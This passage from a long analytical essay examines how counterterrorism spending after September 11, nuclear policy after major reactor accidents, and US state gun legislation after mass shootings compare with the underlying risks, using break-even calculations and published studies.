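| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 750 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 3 every 8 years |
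| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 13 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 67 years |

The first three rows seem very implausible, and the fourth seems little better. There was one attack on the scale of September 11 between 1970 and 2001. If we expect one every 32 years, the average loss is about $6 billion a year, so even a programme that ended such attacks would be worth less than a tenth of $75 billion.

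In the nuclear rows, by contrast, the whole increase in spending would pay for itself if the chance of a nuclear bomb at Grand Central were 3 percent a year and the new spending halved it. Much of the disagreement about counterterrorism is therefore about how likely the very worst attacks are, which is hard to estimate from the historical record because there have been none.

Individual programmes can also be much more or less cost-effective than security spending as a whole. The FBI's counterterrorism work, which cost about $3 billion a year, is worth the money if it removes 90 percent of the risk and an attack like September 11 would otherwise happen at least once every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart think hardened cockpit doors are cost-effective too, but air marshals and full-body scanners are not.

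### Replies to Mueller and Stewart

Mueller and Stewart point out that there were few terrorist plots even in the months just after the attacks, before most of the new security measures were working, so deterrence may not explain why terrorists planned few serious attacks. They reviewed the 54 cases of Islamist terrorism that came to light in the twelve years after September 11, in which 19 people died. Many of the plotters were incompetent, and some of the schemes were as small as putting a grenade in a shopping mall's bin. Passengers and crew stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners with explosives in a shoe in 2001 and in underwear in 2009. The authorities may have foiled bigger plots in secret, but police agencies have usually been eager to publicise their successes.

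A related reply is that terrorists, unlike floods, adapt to defences. The September 11 hijackers watched how airport security worked, took practice flights and apparently chose weapons that the rules allowed. A period without attacks might therefore mean only that terrorists are still looking for a new weakness.

Mueller and Stewart use adaptation to argue the opposite. If a terrorist who cannot get onto a plane attacks a crowded street instead, guarding planes has prevented much less harm than it seems. In the United States, for example, people who wanted to attack the military usually chose recruiting offices in cities rather than well-guarded bases. The argument seems right about guards and scanners but weaker against the FBI, whose investigators can stop a plot whatever its target. Mueller and Stewart also ask why any clever terrorists who had escaped notice had done nothing in more than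 a decade.

Typical attacks may be the wrong guide to expected harm, because two attacks caused about 96 percent of American terrorism deaths from 1970 to 2001, and an average over quiet years is a poor measure of that risk. Mueller and Stewart answer that September 11 was an aberration and that many experts wrongly predicted more attacks like it. Mueller made the point very strongly in a 2022 chapter, claiming that no other terrorist attack, even in a war zone, had caused a tenth as much destruction. In October 2023 the Hamas attack on Israel killed about 1,200 people. Hamas was an armed group that governed neighbouring territory, so its attack is a poor guide to the danger in the United States, but it shows the weakness of arguing that a very large attack will not happen again because it has happened only once.

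They also argue that people who fear a nuclear bomb should want to spend money on stopping terrorists from getting one, and that most of the $75 billion goes to other things.

Finally, terrorism does economic and political damage far beyond the deaths. The deaths on September 11 account for only $20 billion of the $200 billion loss in Mueller and Stewart's estimate, while lost economic output accounts for $70 billion to $140 billion. The calculation with 4,800 lives leaves out this damage, so I think it is much less useful than the table. The table includes the economic losses, and the spending still looks excessive unless attacks at least as large as September 11 are fairly common.

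The table leaves out the cost of wars that an attack might provoke. In principle, visible security at home could be worth a great deal if it made a war less likely, but Mueller and Stewart point out that after September 11 the United States paid for both domestic security and war.

### Was there a better reason for the spending?

Officials had some good reasons for acting quickly in 2001. Intelligence agencies thought there might be as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the country, and Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that security experts expected dozens of similar attacks. Someone who believed this could reasonably have wanted to spend $75 billion a year.

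Fear of hidden al-Qaeda cells explains the first increase in federal homeland security spending much better than the later ones. Spending rose from $20.1 billion in 2001 to $54.3 billion in 2005. By then the FBI and other agencies had not found a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the United States. If fear of such cells was the reason for the spending, the failure to find any should have slowed it, but spending rose to about $75 billion in 2009.

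The Department of Homeland Security was also poorly equipped to notice that it was spending too much. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported in 2010 that the department analysed natural hazards well but had no adequate method for terrorism. In one scheme, the department gave each possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 points for the likelihood of one. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 out of 100, when it should have scored zero, because risk is the product of likelihood, vulnerability and consequences.

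Mueller and Stewart report that Britain spent proportionately less than half as much on homeland security as the United States did, although it seemed to face a considerably greater threat from terrorists at home. The comparison is rough, since terrorists had attacked the United States on a scale that Britain had never experienced. Still, the danger alone does not easily explain how much the United States spent.

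### Did security spending ratchet up?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in a crisis and does not fully shrink afterward. According to Econlib's summary of his evidence, the US government raised taxes, started programmes and took new powers during both world wars and the Great Depression, then reversed many of these measures but remained larger than before. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. His full claim is that government usually stays larger than it would have been if its earlier growth had continued.

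The ratchet idea has limits as a general theory. Econlib's *Government Spending* argues that an earlier version, by the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman, cannot explain why American government spending was stable for a long time before 1929 or why it grew steadily after 1953. A ratchet may still explain what happened to a particular programme.

Aviation security before 2001 doesn't fit the idea well. The 9/11 Commission's staff said that onboard security, including the air marshals, had "eroded to the vanishing point" by the time of the attacks. Passenger screening survived, but its quality declined for years. Evidently, a programme can shrink a great deal if nobody is paying attention to it and airlines want to save money.

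Higgs's theory fits the period after 2001 much better. The FAA lifted a few emergency measures within weeks, including bans on curbside check-in and on carrying cargo and mail on passenger planes. Higgs would expect some retreat like this. But Congress also created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over passenger screening from the airlines' contractors, and the agency has barely shrunk since. In 2013 it had a budget of $7.9 billion and 62,000 employees, according to the Cato Institute. In fiscal year 2025 it had a budget of $11.8 billion and some 58,000 employees, according to a *Reason* column quoted in the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *Time to Privatize Airport Security*. Inflation accounts for most of the budget increase.

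Part of this growth in federal spending came from taking over screening costs that airlines had paid, so it overstates how much more the country as a whole spends on screening. An agency may also keep its budget because people still need it. Evidence of a ratchet would be security measures that lasted although they did little good, but these are hard to identify when nobody checks how well they work. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2003) found that the TSA had collected only limited information on whether its new measures worked.

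The rule about shoes is probably the clearest example of how hard security measures are to remove. The TSA began requiring passengers to take off their shoes in August 2006, nearly five years after the attempted shoe bombing, and dropped the rule only in July 2025, though almost no other country had one. *Reason* attributes the delay to the fear that removing any safeguard will look like a compromise on safety. This is a plausible account of why officials kept the rule for so long, though the fear did not stop them from eventually dropping it.

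The government expanded security measures when public attention to terrorism rose after 2001, but did not cut them back as attention fell. By late 2015, the share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem had fallen from 46 percent to 3 percent, while the TSA remained about as large as ever. The claim that governments neglect known risks fits the years between the Pan Am bombing and September 11 far better than the years since.

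Officials still describe the terrorist threat in words that are hard to compare with a budget. The Department of Homeland Security expected the threat to remain "high" in 2025, but a break-even calculation requires a probability. On the first day of that year, a man drove a rented truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people, an attack that airport screening could not have stopped. The death toll was slightly higher than the average number of people killed by terrorists each year in the United States since 2001.

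## Nuclear policy after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

After September 11, the United States spent more on security, but after nuclear accidents, governments have often closed reactors, cancelled them or declined to build them. The resulting harms are largely fuel bills and air pollution from whatever replaces the reactors. They are easy to miss because most of them never appear in a government budget.

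Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 dominate the history of nuclear accidents, but most such accidents, like most disasters, never attracted much attention. A researcher writing in Slate listed nearly 75 significant nuclear accidents between 1965 and 2000, including one in Buenos Aires in 1983 that few people outside Argentina remember.

The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima help test the premise that the underlying risk is the same before and after a disaster, because most of the reactors that governments closed afterward were undamaged and far from the accident sites. But an accident can reveal that other reactors were more dangerous than anyone had realised. Officials would then have a good reason to change policy even though the risk itself had not changed.

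### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor's core melted, but very little radiation got out.

The accident at Three Mile Island exposed a risk at other reactors that the manufacturer's engineers already knew about. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open in a reactor the company had built at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so no harm resulted. Engineers at the manufacturer urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident in Pennsylvania.

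After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then required better operator training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding area. The industry also set up its own body to inspect plants. These measures dealt fairly directly with what had gone wrong, so public attention was not the only reason for them.

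American reactors continued to open after Three Mile Island, and the number in operation rose steeply through the early 1980s, to 90 in 1985 (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*).

### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986, was far worse. The wrecked reactor released radioactive material for about nine days, and rain brought some of it down as far away as Scotland and Wales. The British government restricted produce from almost 10,000 farms, and some restrictions lasted until 2012.

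The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with serious flaws. Makarin and colleagues attribute the accident to those flaws combined with the operators' negligence. Engineers studied and upgraded every other RBMK afterward. Governments also promised to notify each other of accidents that might affect other countries and to help in an emergency.

Countries with RBMK reactors, the type used at Chernobyl, learned a great deal from the accident, but it was much less informative about Western reactors, which had a different design and usually a strong containment building. Public opinion in the West still shifted against nuclear energy. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of it fell from 35 to 22 percent, while the share with a negative view rose from 32 to 44 percent. According to *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026), Italy shut its last reactor in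 1990 partly in reaction to Chernobyl.

The countries that suffered most from Chernobyl did not give up nuclear power. The plant's other reactors went back into service, and the last ran until 2000. Ukraine came to depend on nuclear power for more than half its electricity. Belarus, where about 70 percent of the fallout landed, opened its first nuclear plant in 2020. The Kennan Institute says that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of it. If that memory were the main influence on nuclear policy, we would expect the countries closest to the disaster to be the most reluctant to use nuclear power.

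### Fossil-fuel interests after Chernobyl

Makarin and colleagues examined the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After Chernobyl, annual growth in the number of operating reactors fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country, depending on the statistical method. Most of the fall was in democracies. Annual growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and by 0 to 0.3 in the other 19. Democracies also had more room for a decline, since they had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985.

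Makarin and colleagues suspected that coal, oil and gas interests had used the public's fear to hold back a competitor. They tested this in the United States by matching fossil-fuel companies' campaign donations to votes in Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. They compared each politician's votes over time, so the results do not simply reflect donations to people who had always opposed nuclear power.

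Before Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more of this money were, if anything, less likely to cast anti-nuclear votes. Afterward, more money was associated with more anti-nuclear votes and fewer pro-nuclear ones. The change was concentrated in close votes and in bills that directly affected nuclear investment. Fossil-fuel companies also increased their donations by about 40 percent relative to other companies in the 1986 election cycle, although that estimate is imprecise. After Fukushima the increase was about 145 percent.

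In Britain, Labour members of parliament sponsored by mining unions gave many more anti-nuclear speeches after Chernobyl, while those sponsored by other unions did not. The mining-sponsored members did not talk more about hospitals or health in general, so a broader concern for public safety does not explain the increase well. Most of the increase came from 1987 onward, when an election was approaching. The miners had lost a long strike in 1985, and the government wanted nuclear power partly to reduce its dependence on them.

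These results support the premise that policy responded to the accident, but public fear may have mattered less than a few organised groups that had opposed nuclear power for decades and now found politicians easier to persuade. The correlation between donations and votes doesn't show that donations changed votes, because a company might give more to a politician whose mind the accident had already changed.

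The slowdown may also have made the remaining reactors less safe. Because democracies built few new plants but still needed electricity, they ran old ones past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to reactors elsewhere, and had a higher predicted rate of accidents. They based this prediction on records of smaller accidents, since there have been too few meltdowns to use.

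They estimate that Chernobyl reduced the number of nuclear plants by 389, and that each additional plant saves about 816,000 years of life by replacing fossil fuels and so reducing air pollution. Multiplying the two gives roughly the 318 million lost life-years they report. They warn that this figure "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin fifteen years after the accident, and they could not estimate the benefit of avoiding meltdowns.

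Another reason for caution is that the figure of 389 assumes that Chernobyl caused the entire difference in growth before and after 1986, and that this difference lasted for 38 years. By that reasoning, the world would now have about twice as many reactors as it does without the accident. Whether that was likely depends on what was happening to the industry before Chernobyl.

### Was construction already ending?

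A rival explanation is that nuclear construction was in trouble long before Chernobyl because plants had become too expensive, growth in electricity demand had slowed, and many people already opposed the plants. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reflects this view in its title.

The dates of reactor orders are the best evidence that the number of operating American reactors would have levelled off around 1990 even without Chernobyl. Most reactors that opened in 1985 had been ordered in the late 1960s or early 1970s. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth in American electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. Utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, and they eventually cancelled every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. They then ordered no more for decades. The number of operating reactors continued to rise for about four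 years after Chernobyl as utilities finished plants they had started long before.

A decision not to order a reactor in 1986 cannot reduce the number that open in 1987, which is a serious problem for any study that counts operating reactors, as Makarin and colleagues do. Chernobyl could have an immediate effect only by delaying or stopping plants already under construction. An earlier abstract, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), attributes the fall to longer construction delays in democracies. Those delays would explain some of the drop, but probably not decades without new orders in the United States.

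The same abstract reports that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. We would expect this if coal and oil companies were blocking reactors, but also if countries with plenty of cheap coal had less use for nuclear power.

Opposition also predated the accidents. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, began lobbying against nuclear power in the mid-1970s, and Germans protested at reactor sites in the same decade.

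The two accounts overlap, however, because accidents can raise costs. Changing a half-built plant makes it more expensive, and regulators demanded some changes because of lessons from Three Mile Island. It seems most likely that economic problems ended the American boom, and that the accidents made a recovery harder there and did more damage to nuclear power in countries such as Italy. On this view, Chernobyl did reduce the number of reactors built, but by far fewer than 389.

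### Germany after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO, the plant's operator, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but had not built defences against one that high. Japan shut down all its reactors over the following year or so, created a new regulator, and required every plant to meet stricter standards before restarting. These measures were reasonable because the disaster had exposed real faults in how Japan protected its reactors.

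Germany is a much better test of whether policy followed attention, because the government had experts examine its own reactors. The country had also argued over nuclear power long before Fukushima. An early draft of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) recounts that a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by about 2022. Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right government later extended the existing reactors' lives into the 2030s. After Fukushima, about 250,000 people protested across the country.

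The government moved very quickly:

- **March 14:** Merkel suspended the extension for three months, according to the German Environment Ministry's *IRRS follow-up Germany 2011* (2011). Federal and state leaders also agreed on a safety review of all seventeen reactors, and eight of the older ones soon went offline.
- **May 17:** The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of experts that advises the government, presented its review.
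- **May 30:** A separate Ethics Commission recommended ending nuclear power within a decade.
- **June 30:** Parliament passed the phase-out by a large majority, less than four months after the accident.

The experts who conducted the safety review judged German plants to be better prepared than Fukushima for power failures and floods, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*. They did not find older plants consistently worse, as operators had added emergency systems to some of the weaker designs. The panel's chairman, Rudolf Wieland, said that no plant got the highest grade on every criterion but that the reactors were robust on the whole, The Local reported. The panel's report made no recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest reactors for good, according to the German Environment Agency's *RSK publishes safety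 review report*.

The Ethics Commission concluded that Fukushima might not have changed the risks of nuclear energy but had changed how people perceived them. This is strong support for the first two premises of the argument, because an official body accepted both while recommending the policy.

Taking some reactors offline while experts checked them was sensible. But if the government had been waiting for information, their fairly reassuring review should have made it more willing to let the reactors run, and Parliament instead closed eight of them permanently.

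Supporters of the phase-out can reasonably reply that the safety review was too narrow. Greens/EFA's *The European "Stress test" for Nuclear Power Plants*, an expert paper for the Green group in the European Parliament, argues that Fukushima showed that a severe accident can happen even in a developed industrial country. Germany does not get large tsunamis, but a fire, a leaking pipe and a human error might combine to produce the same result. Anyone who had believed that only badly run Soviet plants melt down had reason to change their mind after Fukushima, though the review could not settle by how much.

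Most of Germany's nuclear phase-out policy predated the Fukushima accident. The government had already decided to close its reactors by about 2022, and had extended their operating lives less than a year before the accident. As with the *Exxon Valdez* and the Oil Pollution Act, the disaster explains the timing of the law better than its content. Still, the effect was large, because without Fukushima the last reactors would probably have run for another decade or more.

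### What the German phase-out cost

Closing a reactor does harm only if something worse replaces it. In the published version of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data to find out what replaced Germany's reactors. Simply comparing coal use before and after 2011 would have been misleading, because Germany was also building wind and solar power very fast, more than doubling its renewable capacity between 2010 and 2017.

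Researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict each plant's hourly electricity output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the transmission network. They estimated the effect of the nuclear phase-out by running the model with the closures, running it again with the closed reactors still operating, and comparing the results. The data run from 2010 to 2019 (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*).

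Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. Even if coal output did not rise, it was higher than it would have been without the closures. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out was worth it.

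People often quote larger numbers from a 2019 draft by Jarvis and colleagues, which used data only up to 2017. The draft put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about $12 billion a year, and World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* (2020) reported the draft's estimate of 1,100 additional deaths a year. Because that death toll comes from the same draft as the $12 billion, it should not be combined with the published €3 billion to €8 billion.

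A break-even calculation like the one for counterterrorism shows roughly how dangerous the reactors would have to have been to justify the cost of closing them. Suppose a major accident in Germany would cost €300 billion, several times the $68 billion that Makarin and colleagues cite for the emergency response and decontamination at Chernobyl. The closures would then have to prevent one such accident every 100 years to justify a cost of €3 billion a year, or one about every 38 years to justify €8 billion a year.

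Germany had closed ten reactors by the end of 2017. Those closures would break even if German reactors had one major accident for every 375 to 1,000 years of operation. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined 14,000 years, roughly, with three major accidents, or about one every 4,700 years. For the closures to break even, German reactors would have to have had major accidents five to twelve times as often, but the experts had found them better protected than Fukushima.

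The result depends heavily on the cost of an accident. At the world's average accident rate, the closures would pay for themselves if an accident cost more than about €1.4 trillion and the phase-out cost only €3 billion a year. The calculation also leaves out nuclear waste and the value people put on no longer worrying about a meltdown. Even so, the costs of the phase-out probably exceeded its benefits by a wide margin.

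In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the country's nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that a nuclear accident is visible and frightening, whereas nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis.

### The return to nuclear power

By late 2026 several governments had changed course. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that Japan has restarted 15 of the 54 reactors it had before the 2011 disaster. The latest to restart is at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that this reactor is helping Japan meet demand for electricity during a global oil crisis.

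Couture and van de Wiel list several of the changes in Europe, and Spain followed in August:

| Date | Country | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Belgium | Parliament repealed a 2003 law that banned new reactors and set dates for closing old ones |
| March 2026 | Finland | The government proposed a law to make licensing easier |
| June 2026 | Italy | The lower house passed a law to allow nuclear power again |
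| June 2026 | Estonia | Parliament passed the country's first nuclear law |
| August 2026 | Spain | The government let the Almaraz plant run until 2030 |

Spain may go further. The conservative Popular Party and the far-right Vox promised to repeal the country's plan to close all its reactors by 2035, according to Europa Press' *La derogación del cierre nuclear, promesa y reto* (2026). Conservative parties won the general election on November 29, though Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) notes that energy was not the deciding issue.

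So far, the law has changed more than construction has. Couture and van de Wiel note that earlier waves of enthusiasm led to little. Japan's government wants to replace old reactors, but power companies are reluctant to build (Ziegler, *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung*, 2026). Delays and a scandal over data have also hampered Japan's plans (Ziegler, *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken*, 2026).

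### Fading memory or energy needs?

The return to nuclear power may have happened because people have forgotten the accidents, or because they need the electricity more than they used to. If they have forgotten, governments may be starting to neglect the risk again.

The timing suggests that energy needs drove these changes more than fading memories of the accidents did. Memories presumably fade gradually and at different rates in different countries, but many of the changes came within a few years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which made gas scarce and expensive in Europe. A war in the Middle East then disrupted energy markets again. World Nuclear News' *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant* (2026) reported that Spain's ministry gave both wars as its reason for the extension. The official reason is weak evidence by itself, because a government is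 unlikely to say that its memory of Fukushima has faded. But the same government had supported the phase-out, and it kept 2035 as the final closing date, which suggests that it was responding to prices and had not changed its mind about the danger.

Some of the abandoned policies were not reactions to a recent disaster. Belgium passed its phase-out law seventeen years after Chernobyl and eight years before Fukushima. Spain agreed on its closure plan in 2019. Fading memories of an accident are therefore not a very good explanation for why governments abandoned these policies.

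The US government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three closed nuclear plants, according to nuclear-news' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). One is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which went back into service in 1985, six years after the accident in the neighboring reactor, and ran until 2019. All three plants closed largely because their electricity was too expensive, and they are reopening because demand has grown.

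Japan's need for electricity does not by itself explain its return to nuclear power. That need was most urgent just after 2011, when the country had lost almost all of its nuclear power and had to import large amounts of fuel, yet most of its reactors stayed shut for years. Stricter safety standards, lawsuits and the need for local consent caused some of the delay. Public fear probably caused some too, and TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, might have found it impossible to restart a reactor in 2014. The passage of time may have made the return politically possible, while the energy crises gave governments a reason to pursue it.

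Governments have also kept the safety measures they adopted after the accidents. Japanese reactors still have to meet the stricter standards before they restart, and Spain's nuclear regulator reviewed Almaraz before the government extended its licence. A country that reopens a safer reactor because gas has become expensive is not necessarily neglecting the risk.

The energy crises may also be an example of late action on a known danger. European governments had known for years that they depended on Russian gas, but many did little about it until Russia invaded Ukraine. Deschenes said in 2022 that Fukushima had put the risks of nuclear power at the top of the agenda, and that the war was now doing the same for the risks of imported fuel.

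## Gun laws after mass shootings

After a mass shooting in the United States, some people demand stricter gun laws and others want more teachers and guards to carry guns, so a jump in public attention could either tighten or loosen gun laws. By contrast, people who demand action after a nuclear accident mostly want safer reactors or none at all.

Luca and colleagues compared states with and without a mass shooting between 1990 and 2014 and examined whether the new laws tightened or loosened gun control.

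### Which shootings and laws they counted

They counted a shooting if it killed at least four people besides the shooter and had nothing to do with gangs, drugs or other crime. At least three of the dead had to be neither relatives nor romantic partners of the shooter, which left out most killings within families. They found 169 such shootings.

To find out whether the laws became stricter, the researchers hired eight people to read short summaries of them. Two people read each summary, without knowing what the study was about, and decided whether the law tightened gun control, loosened it, did both, did neither, or was too vague to tell. For example, a new felony for firing a gun near a school counts as tightening, and cutting the minimum age for buying a handgun from 21 to 18 counts as loosening.

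The two readers agreed only 52 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance. Luca and colleagues therefore used only the laws that both readers said clearly tightened gun rules (872) or clearly loosened them (312), which made up 37 percent of the total. As a check, they had classified some laws themselves, and when both readers agreed on a direction, their answer matched the researchers' more than 90 percent of the time. So the labels used are fairly trustworthy, but the researchers had to leave out many laws that may have changed policy.

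### How much a death in a mass shooting counts

The 15 percent rise in bills after a mass shooting is an average. Each additional death raised the number of bills by about 2.3 percent. Luca and colleagues estimate that about 125 ordinary gun homicides would produce as many new bills as one death in a mass shooting.

The figure of 125 is very uncertain because it is the effect of a mass-shooting death divided by the effect of an ordinary homicide, and the second effect is so small that it may be zero. If that second effect were at the top of its 95 percent range, the ratio would be about 14. Ordinary homicides are also less random than mass shootings, and their victims are different, so legislators may be reacting partly to who died.

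Risk does not easily explain even a ratio of 14. Luca and colleagues counted 474,693 gun suicides and 341,112 ordinary gun homicides between 1989 and 2014, compared with 940 deaths in public mass shootings.

Mass shootings became slightly more common over the period. Gun deaths of all kinds also rose later, by 45.5 percent between 2004 and 2021, according to research that Chen and Kappelman cite. But a gradual national rise cannot explain why the number of bills jumps in one state in the year after a shooting there.

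Attention is a better explanation. Gun stories on the evening news increased by roughly 300 percent immediately after a mass shooting and stayed above normal for at least a week. Each hour of this coverage was associated with 13 percent more bills, and when Luca and colleagues controlled for coverage, the shooting had no clear separate effect. But the deadliest shootings also get the most coverage, so it is hard to tell whether legislators were responding to the news or to the deaths.

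### Laws that loosened restrictions

Laws are a stricter test than bills of the premise that policy responds, and the results depend on which party controls the legislature:

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | Up 48% | Up 11% (unclear) |
| Gun laws passed | Up 32% | Up 7% (unclear) |
| Laws loosening restrictions | Up 115% | Down about 20% (unclear) |
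| Laws tightening restrictions | About the same (unclear) | About the same (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change at all.

The 115 percent increase starts from a low base. The average state passed one loosening law every four years, and nearly three tightening laws in the same time. The increase therefore amounts to roughly one extra loosening law for every three or four shootings, or somewhat more in Republican states, which already passed such laws more often. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 270 percent.

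The results are only weak evidence that mass shootings do not lead states to tighten gun laws. The data are consistent with an increase in tightening of up to about a third in Democratic states.

Luca and colleagues found that states passed more laws tightening gun control, under both parties, after shootings that killed ten or more people. But this result rests on only 11 cases, each a single state in a single year, so a couple of unusual states could account for it.

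Florida's Republican legislature both tightened and loosened gun laws after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in February 2018. Within weeks it raised the minimum age for buying a rifle from 18 to 21, and the next year it passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns in schools.

Republican legislatures may respond more because supporters of gun rights were more likely than their opponents to write letters and donate money during the years of the study. Gun-control groups also had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association at the time. Many Republican voters also believe that more guns in the right hands reduce crime, so they see a looser law as a sensible response to a shooting. Gun ownership does not seem to explain the pattern, because the results barely changed when Luca and colleagues accounted for it.

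These political conditions may not have lasted. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of stricter laws had since become better organised, and expected them to have specific policies ready whenever guns were in the news.

A mass shooting evidently puts guns on the agenda, but what happens next depends on who is in power and what they already wanted. The evidence supports the premise that policy responds to attention, but mostly for bills. For laws, it supports the premise only in Republican states.

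These figures may understate the response, because a comparison between states misses any nationwide reaction, such as the alarm after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012. Luca and colleagues did check neighbouring states, but found no clear increase in bills or laws there.

### Votes and public opinion

Legislators who pass a law after a shooting may have changed their minds, or they may have brought forward something they already supported. Chen and Kappelman found that legislators' positions did not measurably change after a shooting in their own district, which points to the second explanation. They calculated a yearly score for each legislator from the legislator's votes, starting from ratings of 15,299 gun bills by the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control. They had enough data for 90 legislators and 53 shootings.

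The result was the same for Democrats and Republicans, for school shootings, and for shootings that killed nine or more people. The affected districts also did not later elect people with different positions on guns.

It is unclear whether Sandy Hook is an exception. After the shooting, John McKinney, the area's Republican state senator, helped pass a gun-control law that people at the time called the toughest in the country. His score moved a long way toward gun control, but Chen and Kappelman found that shifts this large were just as common among legislators who had no shooting in their district. Some of his shift may also have come before the shooting, since nearly all of it is in his score for 2012 and the shooting took place on December 14 of that year.

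However, the scores come from comparing legislators who voted on the same bills, so they would probably stay about the same if a whole legislature became more favourable to gun control at once. The study is therefore good evidence that legislators near a shooting don't break away from their colleagues, but weaker evidence that no legislators change their minds.

Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five California legislators whose districts had had mass shootings. Some wanted to use the public's attention while they had it, but felt they could not depart far from their party's position. One Republican recalled the party warning that each tweet about gun control would add $1 million to the cost of defending the seat. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm this, but they found that the legislator posted nothing about gun policy for 181 days after the shooting.

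Public opinion doesn't explain the laws very well either. In 2022 Gallup polling, 92 percent of Americans supported background checks for all gun sales, including 90 percent of Republicans. The share dissatisfied with the country's gun laws rose from 42 percent in 2012 to 56 percent in 2022, although some of these people may have thought the laws too strict. Chen and Kappelman cite other research that finds little change in opinion after individual shootings.

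Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that a mass shooting reduced the Republican share of the vote by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened. A loss of that size can decide a close race, but most legislators in safe seats could ignore it.

### Overreaction or the end of a deadlock?

Legislators write many bills in response to mass shootings, which account for about 0.1 percent of gun deaths. Luca and colleagues caution that this may not be an overreaction, because a shooting may only have ended a deadlock over policies that already had support. Universal background checks, which have had broad support for years, would be a good example. Another would be arming teachers, which some Republicans had long wanted.

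Mass shootings cause a small share of gun deaths, but a law proposed in response to one could also prevent suicides and ordinary homicides if it covers every gun sale. Luca and colleagues concluded in an earlier study that waiting periods for handguns reduce gun deaths. A law that reduced total gun deaths by 1 percent would save more than seven times as many lives as ending mass shootings altogether.

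Luca and colleagues tried to test whether the laws that follow mass shootings reduce other gun deaths, but there were too few shootings for a reliable answer. So although legislators respond out of proportion to the number of people killed, we don't know whether the resulting laws do too much or too little.

### Britain, Australia and New Zealand

Other countries have tightened national gun laws after a single shooting. In March 1996 a man killed 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland. The judge who led the official inquiry preferred a rule that owners disable their handguns when not using them. The Conservative government went further and banned all but the smallest-calibre handguns in 1997, and Labour banned most of the rest after winning that year's election.

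The following month, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. The Daily Aus' *NSW becomes first state to roll out gun buyback scheme* reports that within 12 days, Australian leaders developed a National Firearms Agreement that severely restricted semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. The federal government then bought 650,000 guns for around $300 million, which it covered with a one-off tax.

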